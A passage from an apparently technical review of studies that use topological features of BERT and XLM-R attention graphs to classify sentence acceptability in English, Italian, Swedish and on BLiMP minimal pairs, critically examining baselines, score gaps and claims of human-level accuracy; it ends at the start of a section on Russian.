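The barcodes did group heads in another way. In the maps for components, a small, dense cluster of mostly the same heads appeared in sentence after sentence. The cluster had 23 heads for one sentence and 30 for another, and 20 heads were in both. Two random sets of those sizes would share about five. Perez and Reinauer take this as evidence that heads specialise in particular information. However, they found no pattern shared by the barcodes in the cluster, so it is unknown what these heads might specialise in.

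### Adversarial attacks on film reviews

An adversarial attack changes a few words of a text to make a classifier change its answer. Perez and Reinauer report that their topological classifier resists such attacks better than BERT. They ran this test on the SST2 reviews and deliberately left out CoLA. A typical attack on a CoLA sentence makes it ungrammatical, and the software counts the attack as a success when the classifier changes its answer, even though the new answer is correct.

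Perez and Reinauer generated 100 attacks against BERT and kept the 89 that succeeded. One of them changed "a charming and often affecting journey" to "a cutie and often afflicts journey", which flipped BERT's prediction from positive to negative. The topological classifier's prediction stayed the same in 46 of the 89 cases. With fewer heads, that number ranged from 39 to 52, with no clear trend.

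The comparison favours the topological classifier. The attack software searched for changes that would fool BERT, and the test set contains only the changes that did, so BERT's score is zero by construction. A classifier with different weaknesses would survive some of these attacks even if it were just as easy to fool. A fair comparison would require running the same search against the topological classifier and counting how often the search succeeds.

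## Attention topology as an acceptability classifier in English, Italian and Swedish

The studies of Betti numbers and persistence images used only English sentences and fine-tuned models. Cherniavskii and colleagues extended the experiment to Italian and Swedish, tested both frozen and fine-tuned models, and gave their classifier all three families of features. With frozen models, the features outperformed the baseline in every language. With fine-tuned models, the features produced large gains on the development data in English and Italian, but only small gains or losses on the test data.

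### Italian textbooks and Swedish essays

In *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021) followed CoLA's method to build an Italian corpus, ItaCoLA. They copied 9,722 sentences by hand from 12 linguistics publications and kept the original authors' judgments. One of the unacceptable sentences is "*Questa donna mi hanno colpito" ("This woman have impressed me"), which has a singular subject and a plural verb. The sentences average six tokens, and 84.5% are acceptable.

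ItaCoLA has 7,801 training, 946 development and 975 test sentences. Each of the 12 sources is equally represented in all three parts. The Italian test set is therefore in-domain, unlike the out-of-domain set in English.

The Swedish corpus, DaLAJ (Volodina, Mohammed and Klezl, 2021), contains real mistakes instead of textbook examples. Its sentences come from essays by adult learners of Swedish, which annotators had already corrected. Each corrected sentence is paired with a version that keeps only one of the learner's errors. Of the 4,798 pairs, 3,442 involve a wrong word or phrase, and nearly all the others involve a badly formed word or compound. One learner wrote "Alla blir *busiga med sociala medier" to say that everyone is busy with social media, but "busig" means "mischievous", and the right word is "upptagna". Half of the sentences are acceptable. Cherniavskii and colleagues used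 6,870 sentences for training, 892 for development and 952 for testing.

### Models and classifiers

For each language, Cherniavskii and colleagues used a BERT model pretrained on that language, along with XLM-R, a single model pretrained on web text in many languages. Each model has 144 heads. The baseline is again a linear layer on the summary vector for frozen models and the model's own classification for fine-tuned ones, which were trained here for four epochs.

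They then trained two logistic regressions on the attention graphs of each model. One uses only H0M, the mean length of the component bars, which gives 144 numbers per sentence. The other uses all three families of features, labelled "TDA" in the tables below.

### Frozen models

The table gives MCCs for the frozen models. In English, "test" means the out-of-domain development set.

| Frozen model | Baseline, dev. | H0M, dev. | TDA, dev. | Baseline, test | H0M, test | TDA, test |
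|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.037 | 0.338 | 0.420 | 0.082 | 0.372 | 0.420 |
| English XLM-R | 0.041 | 0.209 | 0.336 | 0.072 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Italian BERT | 0.032 | 0.124 | 0.478 | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.352 |
| Italian XLM-R | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.411 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.208 |
| Swedish BERT | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.243 | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.289 |
| Swedish XLM-R | 0.069 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.038 | 0.237 | 0.218 |

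The TDA features beat the baseline in every row, by 0.101 to 0.338 on the test data, so pretraining alone leaves information about acceptability in the attention weights.

For English BERT, H0M alone raises the out-of-domain score from 0.082 to 0.372, and all the other features together add only 0.048. For Italian BERT, H0M alone scores below the baseline on the test data, so the improvement there depends on the other features.

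However, the baselines are very weak. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, found that BERT-type models keep only about 64% of their normal quality, averaged over several language tasks, when only the output layers are trained. They also found that performance on some tasks, including CoLA, often improves drastically as more layers are trained. BERT's summary vector is also a poor source of grammatical information, because pretraining uses it to predict whether one passage follows another.

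Other frozen sentence vectors do better. In *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt and Bowman (2019) trained a small classifier on the frozen output of an older recurrent network and scored 0.320 on CoLA's hidden test set. The results for frozen BERT therefore show that its attention graphs contain information about acceptability, but not that they contain more than its token vectors do. Cherniavskii and colleagues did not test a classifier on the token vectors.

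### Fine-tuned models

| Fine-tuned model | Baseline, dev. | H0M, dev. | TDA, dev. | Baseline, test | H0M, test | TDA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| English XLM-R | 0.517 | 0.532 | 0.683 | 0.489 | 0.445 | 0.522 |
| Italian BERT | 0.351 | 0.361 | 0.597 | 0.382 | 0.370 | 0.424 |
| Italian XLM-R | 0.397 | 0.370 | 0.683 | 0.434 | 0.397 | 0.398 |
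| Swedish BERT | 0.462 | 0.542 | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.478 |
| Swedish XLM-R | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.255 | 0.297 | 0.295 | 0.322 |

Cherniavskii and colleagues report improvements of up to 0.14 for English, 0.24 for Italian and 0.08 for Swedish, all with single-language BERT models on the development data. The Swedish gain comes from H0M, but on the test data H0M lowers the score from 0.500 to 0.375. Averaged over the six rows, the TDA features raise the MCC by 0.139 on the development data and by 0.012 on the test data.

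In English, the classifier with TDA features gets 29 more of the 527 in-domain sentences right than BERT, but only about six more of the 516 out-of-domain sentences. Its out-of-domain MCC gain of 0.029 is small compared with the uncertainty of such scores. AlMarri calculated a 95% interval from 0.464 to 0.623 for another fine-tuned BERT, which had an MCC of 0.545 on almost the same sentences. The difference between two classifiers on the same sentences is usually less uncertain than either score, but Cherniavskii and colleagues report neither intervals nor repeated runs.

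In Italian, the TDA features raise BERT's test score from 0.382 to 0.424, although the classifier correctly classifies about four fewer of the 975 sentences. This can happen when a classifier detects more of the rare unacceptable sentences but also rejects more of the acceptable ones. For XLM-R, the same features raise the development score from 0.397 to 0.683 but lower the test score from 0.434 to 0.398.

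### The gap between development and test scores

The English results alone would suggest that the features reflect habits of particular linguistics authors that do not carry over to other sources. This cannot explain the Italian results, because the Italian development and test sentences come from the same 12 sources. The Italian test set is not harder either, since both fine-tuned baselines score slightly higher on it than on the development set.

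A more likely explanation is that Cherniavskii and colleagues used the development data to choose the classifier's settings, as Proskurina and colleagues did in their later study. Cherniavskii and colleagues do not describe how they chose the settings. But XLM-R's Italian score falls by 0.285 from development to test, which is too large a drop to be chance and larger than one would expect from picking the best of a few settings. The cause of the drop is unclear, and the test scores are the safer guide to how much the features add.

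The Italian BERT baseline also looks too low. Trotta and colleagues fine-tuned an Italian BERT for 12 epochs and scored 0.603 on the same test set, averaged over ten runs. Cherniavskii and colleagues got 0.382 after four epochs, and 0.424 with TDA features. The two teams' XLM-R scores are close, at 0.440 and 0.434. Perez and Reinauer's advantage over BERT mostly disappeared once BERT was trained for longer, and the same might happen to the gain from TDA features here.

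The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, could also be responsible. Cherniavskii and colleagues report a rate of 0.01 or 0.001, at least 50 times the rate Trotta and colleagues used for XLM-R. The reported values may be a misprint, because models like BERT usually fail to learn at such high rates.

### Why Swedish word choice is difficult

The TDA features lower the fine-tuned Swedish BERT's score on both the development and the test data. Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest that the features may miss the errors of word choice and word formation that make up DaLAJ.

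This is plausible given how the features work. "Busiga" and "upptagna" are both plural adjectives in the same position, so a head that follows sentence structure may attend to them in much the same way. The Betti numbers and bars carry no word labels, so they can reveal the mistake only if the wrong word changes the strength of the links. In "*Questa donna mi hanno colpito", by contrast, the subject and verb disagree in number, and some heads may well respond to that.

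Word-choice errors are also difficult for other methods. Volodina and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Swedish BERT's word vectors and got at most 58% of the test sentences right, where guessing gives 50%. Their best network reached 62.5% on word formation but only 57.2% on word choice, even though the training data had far more examples of word choice. They give three possible reasons:

- Some corrections are a matter of taste, such as replacing "personer" (persons) with "människor" (people).
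- Some depend on missing context. "Ni får inte" ("You may not") is a perfectly good sentence, but the learner's text called for "must".
- Some concern prepositions, such as taking a boat "towards" a city instead of "to" it.

No classifier could detect an error in a sentence like "Ni får inte". But fine-tuned Swedish BERT classifies 74.2% of the test sentences correctly, so many of the errors are detectable.

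Cherniavskii and colleagues did not break their Swedish results down by error type, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The features do carry some information about DaLAJ's labels, since they raise the frozen Swedish BERT's test score from 0.188 to 0.289. A better test could use the expanded DaLAJ from Volodina, Mohammad and colleagues (2023), which has 44,654 sentences and adds errors of inflection, syntax, spelling and punctuation. If the hypothesis is right, the features should help more with syntactic errors than with lexical ones.

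### Results by grammatical construction

For English, Cherniavskii and colleagues could compare constructions, because Warstadt and Bowman had annotated all 1,043 development sentences. One of the two, a trained linguist, marked which of 59 grammatical features each sentence contains and grouped them into 13 major classes. The classes overlap, and the average sentence belongs to about three of them. For each class, Cherniavskii and colleagues computed the MCC of the fine-tuned models and their topological classifiers on the sentences in that class. They plotted the scores without listing the numbers, but describe the pattern for the TDA features as follows:

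| Class | Sentences | Example | TDA classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87 | Bo ate an apple | strong |
| Argument types | 428 | Bo voted for Jones | strong |
| Argument alternations | 421 | I baked Bo a cake | strong |
| Auxiliaries | 340 | I can win | strong |
| Complement clauses | 190 | I think Bo's crazy | strong |
| Infinitives | 170 | Bo wants to win | strong |
| Questions | 222 | I know who you are | moderate |
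| Adjuncts | 226 | Bo sang with Jo | moderate |
| Determiners | 178 | two of the boys | moderate |

"Arguments" are the phrases that a verb requires or allows, such as the one naming the person who receives the cake. Adjuncts are optional additions. "Questions" includes ordinary questions, embedded questions and relative clauses.

Much of this pattern also appears in classifiers that don't use topological features. Warstadt and Bowman tested the large version of BERT, an early GPT model and the recurrent network on the same sentences. All three did best on simple sentences, did well on unusual argument structures and had trouble with questions. Warstadt and Bowman suggest that models may fail to recognise long-distance links, such as the one between "what" and "ate" in "What do you think I ate?" The topological classifiers take their input from a fine-tuned BERT, so their strengths and weaknesses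 may simply come from that model.

Cherniavskii and colleagues mention negative polarity items and comparatives among the constructions with moderate scores. A negative polarity item is a word that usually needs a negation or something similar nearby, like "any" in "I don't have any pie". But of the 178 sentences in the determiner class, 139 contain a quantifier, while only 25 contain a comparative and 29 a negative polarity item or a related use of "any". Warstadt and Bowman do not discuss any feature that occurs in fewer than 50 sentences. The moderate score for the class is therefore weak evidence about negative polarity items or comparatives in particular.

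A class label also shows only that a sentence contains a construction, which may not be what makes the sentence unacceptable. "*Us love they" counts as a simple sentence because it has a plain subject, verb and object, but it is unacceptable because its pronouns are in the wrong case. A high score on simple sentences therefore does not show that the classifier has learned basic sentence structure. The annotated set also combines in-domain and out-of-domain sentences. Since the TDA features help much more in domain, much of their advantage within each class may come from the in-domain sentences.

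### Compressing the features

The 144 heads yield many TDA features that often nearly duplicate one another, which makes the coefficients of a logistic regression hard to interpret. Cherniavskii and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to compress the features of the fine-tuned English BERT into a smaller number of weighted sums, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between sentences as a single weighted sum can. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

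The analysis had four steps:

1. Put all features on the same scale.
2. Replace them with 100 principal components.
3. Train a logistic regression on the components.
4. Measure how much each component contributes to the predictions.

Cherniavskii and colleagues used cross-validation within the training set to choose the number of components from the multiples of ten up to 100. The best was 100, the largest option, so more components might have worked better.

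| Input to the classifier | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT's own output | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| All TDA features | 0.725 | 0.565 |
| 100 components | 0.632 | 0.558 |
| Six components | 0.615 | 0.541 |
| Component 1 alone | 0.609 | 0.482 |

Compression lowers the score by 0.093 in domain but only 0.007 out of domain, so most of the information it discards helped only on in-domain sentences. With 100 components, the gain over BERT is 0.052 in domain and 0.022 out of domain. The gap between these two gains is much smaller than with the full feature set.

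### Shapley values and the leading components

Cherniavskii and colleagues used Shapley values to measure each component's contribution. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the winnings rise when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the components, and the winnings are the classifier's score for a sentence.

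For logistic regression, this average reduces to a short formula if the components are treated as independent. The score before its conversion to a probability is a weighted sum, so the order of joining makes no difference:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the coefficient of component i, xᵢ is its value for the sentence, and x̄ᵢ is its average value. A component contributes a lot if its coefficient is large and its value for the sentence is far from average. Cherniavskii and colleagues rank the components by the average absolute value of φ. The component numbers start from 0.

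| Component | Average size of φ | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.179 | Edges, links per token and connected components in last-layer heads |
| 7 | 0.601 | Cycles in the same heads |
| 9 | 0.442 | Distances to most attention patterns, lower and middle layers |
| 24 | 0.296 | Graph counts in the first and last layers |
| 12 | 0.278 | Attention to CLS and to the next token |
| 0 | 0.274 | Sentence length in tokens |

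Component 1 dominates the predictions. Some individual values in the analysis lie far outside the range from −1 to 1, so they must be in log-odds rather than probabilities. For component 1, a shift of 3.179 multiplies or divides the odds that a sentence is acceptable by about 24, compared with only 1.8 for component 7.

Component 1 mostly reflects how many strong links the last-layer heads make. Edges and links per token are simple counts that don't require persistent homology. Component 1 alone scores higher than BERT's output in domain (0.609 against 0.580) but well below it out of domain (0.482 against 0.536). The other five leading components add almost nothing in domain and 0.059 out of domain.

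Cherniavskii and colleagues note that fine-tuning affects the last layer most. The model's classification may be largely determined by that layer, and the number of strong links may partly reflect it. They did not repeat the component analysis on the frozen model, which would show whether the same counts matter before BERT is trained on any labels.

Component 0 comes from features that equal the number of tokens in the sentence. The rest of the feature set also encodes length, since AlMarri later proved that the sum and mean of the component bars together determine the token count. Warstadt and Bowman found that BERT and GPT are less accurate on long sentences than on short ones, so length information might indirectly help a classifier that uses these models' internal states.

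Some smaller components matter mainly for particular constructions. Component 12 has more influence on sentences with negative polarity items or clauses that omit "that", as in "I think Bo's crazy". Component 15, which measures attention to the first token in the middle and higher layers, matters for passives. Attention to the full stop varies a lot between sentences but contributes almost nothing to any class. These findings describe influence rather than accuracy, because a component gets a high average whether it pushes the classifier toward the right or wrong answer.

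Cherniavskii and colleagues also looked for visible differences in individual heads. In head [10; 0], for example, H0S is distributed differently for acceptable and unacceptable sentences with question-like constructions. Similar shifts appear in head [10; 3] for simple sentences and in head [11; 4] for sentences with bound pronouns, such as "Bo thinks he won". With 144 heads to choose from, though, some would show a difference by chance, and the study reports no statistical test for these examples.

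### Number of heads and computing time

Most of the 144 heads are unnecessary for English. Cherniavskii and colleagues scored each head by the highest correlation between any of its features and the label on the training set, then trained classifiers on only the top-ranked heads. Fewer than 40 heads were enough for what they call satisfactory scores. They scored each head separately, as Kushnareva and colleagues did in their ranking for Betti numbers, so choosing heads that carry complementary information might reduce the number further.

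Using fewer heads also saves time. Computing the features took up to two hours on the acceptability corpora, with 70% of the time going to barcodes, 24% to graph counts and 6% to pattern distances. For a text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, computing H0M for all 144 heads took 2.41 seconds on a Tesla K80, an older graphics processor.

The features differ greatly in computing time. Computing β0 takes time proportional to the number of tokens and edges, and β1 then takes only one subtraction and one addition. The number of simple directed cycles can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so Cherniavskii and colleagues stop counting at a fixed limit. In graphs with many strong links, this feature therefore shows only that the count reached the limit.

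## Choosing the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair

The classifiers for CoLA and its Italian and Swedish counterparts learned from thousands of labelled sentences, but Cherniavskii and colleagues also ran an experiment without training a classifier. Given two nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, they tried to pick the acceptable one by comparing the attention graphs of a frozen model. They used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type model pretrained on about 160 GB of text, compared with BERT's 17 GB. With RoBERTa, the best version of the method was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. However, this version depended on labelled pairs to find the right attention heads, so the result is less impressive than the comparison with humans suggests.

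### The BLiMP benchmark

Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, introduced the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 types of pair and 1,000 pairs of each type. The types cover 12 grammatical phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Pair types | Acceptable / unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself |
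| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs |
| Ellipsis | 2 | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find |
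| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla |

Binding concerns which noun a pronoun can refer to. Filler-gap pairs test the link between a question word and the empty position it belongs in. Islands are the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of.

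Linguists wrote a template for each pair type, and a script filled it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them, so neither length nor unusual words should reveal which sentence is acceptable. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in such a pair are equally odd.

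Unlike CoLA, BLiMP doesn't require training on acceptability labels. A researcher can check which sentence in a pair gets the higher probability from a pretrained model, and needs the labels only to count the correct answers.

### Scoring by word probability

A model like GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the sentence. BERT looks at the words on both sides, so it gives no such product. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead hid each token in turn, let the model predict it from all the others, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities:

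score(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all other tokens of W)

The method chooses the sentence with the higher score as the acceptable one. Its accuracy on BLiMP is 84.2% with BERT-base, 85.4% with RoBERTa-base and 86.5% with RoBERTa-large. These are the main baselines for the attention graphs, and they may be slightly too low. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows that the method inflates the scores of words that the model splits into several tokens, because the model can easily guess the hidden token from the visible ones. The paper's corrected version works better, and the choice of version affects BLiMP results.

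### Two rules for attention graphs

Cherniavskii and colleagues replace the sentence's probability with a property of one head's attention graph. Their two rules are:

- **H0M:** choose the sentence with the lower H0M, the mean length of the component bars. This is the sentence whose tokens the head ties together with stronger links.
- **RTD:** compute the Representation Topology Divergence between the two graphs in both directions. Choose sentence a if RTD(a, b) is smaller than RTD(b, a), and sentence b otherwise.

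Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022) developed RTD in *Representation Topology Divergence* to compare two neural representations of the same data. It requires a one-to-one match between the points of the two graphs. For a minimal pair, each token matches the token in the same position in the other sentence.

For example, let sentence a be "Cheryl had trained Tara" and sentence b be the unacceptable "Cheryl had murmured Tara", with "trained" and "murmured" treated as the same point. As the permitted distance rises from 0, edges appear in each graph, and the edges present in both form the shared graph. Computing RTD(a, b) involves finding edges of graph b that join two separate pieces of the shared graph.

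In the example from Cherniavskii and colleagues, an edge appears in graph b at distance 0.47 between "murmured" and a piece that contains CLS, SEP, "Tara" and the full stop. Graph a doesn't have this edge yet, so the two pieces remain separate in the shared graph. At 0.65 the edge is present in both graphs and the pieces join. This gives a bar from 0.47 to 0.65, with a length of 0.18. RTD(a, b) is the sum of the lengths of all such bars.

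This bar counts against the acceptable sentence because it records a link that forms earlier in the unacceptable one. The rule can still pick "trained" if other links form earlier in graph a than in graph b, which would appear as bars in RTD(b, a).

### The doubled graph

To get these bars out of standard software, Cherniavskii and colleagues build a single graph with two points for every token i, called vᵢ and uᵢ. The distances are:

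| Edge | Distance |
|---|---|
| vᵢ to vⱼ | 0 |
| vᵢ to uᵢ | 0 |
| uᵢ to uⱼ | distance between i and j in graph b |
| vᵢ to uⱼ | the larger of the distances in a and b |

All the points are connected from the start, so there are no component bars and the information is in the loops. Suppose tokens i and j are 0.65 apart in graph a and 0.47 apart in graph b. At 0.47, the edge from uᵢ to uⱼ closes a loop through uᵢ, uⱼ, vⱼ and vᵢ. At 0.65, the edge from vᵢ to uⱼ splits the loop into two filled triangles, so its bar runs from 0.47 to 0.65. If the tokens were closer in a than in b, both edges would appear at the same distance and the loop would be filled as soon as it formed, leaving no bar. This is why RTD gives different values when a and b are swapped.

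Tokens cannot be matched one to one when one sentence has more than the other, so Cherniavskii and colleagues cut the longer sentence to the length of the shorter one. They acknowledge that this may remove tokens that matter for the judgment, but most BLiMP pairs have the same number of tokens in both sentences.

### Why the rules mostly agree

RTD looks like a much richer measure than H0M, but a short calculation shows that the two rules are nearly the same. Consider only the part of RTD that concerns connected pieces. At each permitted distance, the number of open bars in RTD(a, b) is the number of pieces in the shared graph minus the number in graph b. Adding this up over all distances gives a difference between two sums of component bars:

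- RTD(a, b) = H0S(shared) − H0S(b)
- RTD(b, a) = H0S(shared) − H0S(a)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the shared graph and leaves H0S(a) − H0S(b). So RTD(a, b) is smaller exactly when H0S(a) is smaller. For sentences with the same number of tokens, this is the H0M rule.

In *RTD-Lite*, Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) proved a similar formula for a simplified RTD, which is also a difference between the weights of two minimum spanning trees. Their version rescales the graphs and keeps the smaller of the two distances, whereas the attention study keeps the larger. Swapping the graphs still leaves only the difference between the two trees.

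The full RTD can disagree with H0M because it also counts some loops that exist in one graph but not in the shared one. Truncation also matters, as Cherniavskii and colleagues say they used only the "forward-looking part" of attention for RTD. These differences are small for BERT. The two rules select the same best head for ten of the 12 phenomena, and the accuracies of these heads differ by at most 0.9 points. Computing RTD on BLiMP took 15.7 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for H0M.

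### Choosing the heads

Each of the 144 heads can be used to judge a pair, but most are not very accurate. Cherniavskii and colleagues therefore used BLiMP's own scripts to generate up to 100 new labelled pairs for each of the 67 types, up to 6,700 in total, none of which occur in BLiMP. They used these pairs to find accurate heads, then tested the selected heads on BLiMP itself.

The search covers the direction of the rule as well as the head. A head may do better if one picks the sentence with the *higher* H0M, so there are 288 combinations of head and direction to try. The four set-ups are:

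- **Top head:** the single combination with the highest accuracy on all the generated pairs.
- **Phenomenon heads:** the best combination for each of the 12 phenomena. To use these, one has to know which phenomenon a pair belongs to.
- **Ensemble:** a group of heads that decides by majority vote.
- **All heads:** a majority vote of all 144, with ties broken at random. This set-up involves no selection.

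There are too many possible groups of heads to try them all, so Cherniavskii and colleagues use beam search. The search starts from single heads and adds two at a time, so that the group size stays odd and the vote cannot tie. It keeps an enlarged group only if it is more accurate than the group it came from, and carries at most the 40 best into the next round. It stops when no addition improves accuracy. The resulting ensembles have between 9 and 59 heads. RoBERTa's ensembles are smaller than BERT's and lie mostly in the middle and higher layers, while BERT's draw on all layers.

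### Overall accuracy

Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| H0M, top head | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| H0M, phenomenon heads | 81.7% | 86.5% |
| H0M, ensemble | 84.3% | 87.8% |
| H0M, all heads | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| RTD, top head | 75.4% | 80.8% |
| RTD, phenomenon heads | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| RTD, ensemble | 85.8% | 88.9% |
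| RTD, all heads | 65.3% | 74.3% |

A single attention head can pick the acceptable sentence surprisingly often. BERT's head [8; 0] is right on three out of four pairs, and RoBERTa's head [11; 10] on four out of five. The rule uses one number per sentence and no information about the words.

The vote of all heads is much less accurate. With BERT and H0M, it is slightly below chance on filler-gap pairs (47.3%) and island effects (49.5%), and at chance on quantifiers (50.0%). So stronger links are not a general sign of an acceptable sentence. Some heads do have stronger links in the acceptable sentence for some constructions, but labelled pairs are needed to identify those heads.

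The ensembles score 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with RTD than with H0M. I would not give this difference much weight, because the two rules give nearly the same results for each head, at least in BERT. The beam search may have happened to find a better group of heads with RTD.

### Heads and phenomena

The next table shows RTD accuracies, in percent, for some phenomena. "Best head" is the head selected for each phenomenon, while the ensemble was selected on all phenomena together.

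| Phenomenon and model | Best head | Its accuracy | Ensemble | Word probabilities | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement, BERT | [7; 0] | 96.7 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| Binding, BERT | [7; 0] | 80.4 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 87.3 |
| Binding, RoBERTa | [9; 5] | 90.3 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| Quantifiers, BERT | [3; 7] | 81.2 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 86.6 |
| Island effects, BERT | [9; 7] | 72.2 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 84.9 |
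| Island effects, RoBERTa | [3; 5] | 78.9 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity, RoBERTa | [10; 2] | 91.3 | 94.2 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure, RoBERTa | [9; 8] | 80.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 90.0 |

BERT's head [7; 0] is the best one for both binding and determiner-noun agreement, which have little to do with each other in grammar. Cherniavskii and colleagues take cases like this as evidence that one head can have several linguistic functions. But the vote of all 144 heads gets 86.0% on determiner-noun agreement, so many heads can handle it, and [7; 0] may be the best by only a small margin. RoBERTa's head [9; 5] is a more convincing example. It is the best head for both binding and anaphor agreement, which both involve words like "himself". It reaches 97.6% on anaphor agreement, and on binding it scores 12.5 points higher than RoBERTa's word probabilities.

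Island effects are harder for single heads. Ensembles of heads raise accuracy on them by 4 to 5 points, and Cherniavskii and colleagues conclude that groups of heads capture islands better than any one head does. This is true, but the advantage isn't specific to islands. With ensembles, BERT's accuracy on negative polarity items rises even more, from 84.4% to 92.5%.

The gap between the RoBERTa ensemble and humans is largest on argument structure. "Disturbing" can take a person as an object but "boasting" can't, and this difference depends on the individual verb. The Swedish word-choice errors similarly depended on individual words, and both kinds of error are hard to detect from a graph without word labels.

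A head can score highly without being sensitive to the rule a pair tests. In a pair like "The truck has clearly / ever tipped over", a head that always links "ever" weakly would choose correctly even if negation had no effect on it. Warstadt and colleagues give a similar warning about word probabilities. The models they tested mostly recognised a filler-gap sentence that lacked a necessary gap, but failed when the sentence contained a gap it should not have. A model that had learned the rule linking question words to gaps should manage both. An experiment that alters the head would be needed to show that the model uses it.

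### Is this human-level performance?

Cherniavskii and colleagues describe their best result as human-level and say it outperforms nine language models, but both comparisons are weaker than they sound.

The language models used no labelled pairs, while the ensemble needed up to 6,700. Cherniavskii and colleagues concede in a footnote that their set-up may contradict the original task, which was to test pretrained models without supervision, but they point out that they never change the model's parameters. However, choosing among 288 combinations of head and direction, and then among groups of them, is still learning from labels. Among methods that use no labelled pairs, word probabilities beat the vote of all heads by 11 points for RoBERTa and 19 for BERT.

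The pairs used to select heads also come from the same templates as the test pairs. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for often producing sentences with little structural variety. A head that works on 100 sentences from a template will therefore probably work on the next 1,000, whatever the reason for its success. A stricter test would select heads on some pair types and evaluate them on others, but Cherniavskii and colleagues don't report one.

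In their defence, they found that the method can work with very few labels. They repeated the selection of RTD ensembles with 1 to 100 pairs per phenomenon and averaged the results over ten runs. A single pair was enough to reach 80% or more on some phenomena:

| Phenomenon | BERT, one pair | BERT, all heads | RoBERTa, one pair | RoBERTa, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 80% | 77.8% | 90% | 81.1% |
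| Determiner-noun agreement | 84% | 86.0% | 87% | 89.9% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 80% | 72.6% | 83% | 74.9% |
| Irregular forms | 85% | 91.0% | – | – |

Most heads already give the right answer on these phenomena. In three of the seven cases, the vote of all heads, which needs no labelled pairs, is more accurate than using a single pair. The single pair helps with subject-verb agreement, and with anaphor agreement in RoBERTa. For quantifiers, negative polarity items and ellipsis, accuracy varied by 6 to 10 points depending on the number of pairs, so a small sample is riskier there.

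The margin over humans is also tiny. The 88.9% is the best of five runs, so the average is probably lower. The published scores for the 12 phenomena, weighted by the number of pair types, average 88.3% instead of 88.9%, which is just below the human score. The same weighting does reproduce the overall scores of humans and the other three ensembles. The human score is uncertain by at least 0.4 points, since it comes from about 6,700 judgments.

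More importantly, the human score of 88.6% is how often an individual agreed with the label. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs of each type, and some of the disagreements were lapses of attention that a vote would remove. When they took the majority verdict for each pair, agreement rose to 96.4%. An ensemble of heads is also a majority vote, so 96.4% is arguably the fairer target, and RoBERTa's ensemble is more than seven points below it.

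Newer language models have come much closer to human performance. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the more natural sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs. The models chose the same sentence as the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people.

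## Russian and English compared by type of error

CoLA's construction labels do not show what is wrong with a sentence, but the Russian corpus RuCoLA labels every unacceptable sentence with a type of error. Proskurina and colleagues used these labels to test which errors topological features help detect, and ran the same comparison on English. With Russian BERT, the features raised the detection rate for every type of error. However, most of the increase occurs because the classifier rejects more sentences overall, including acceptable ones, and the increase does not recur with a stronger Russian model.

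### The Russian corpus

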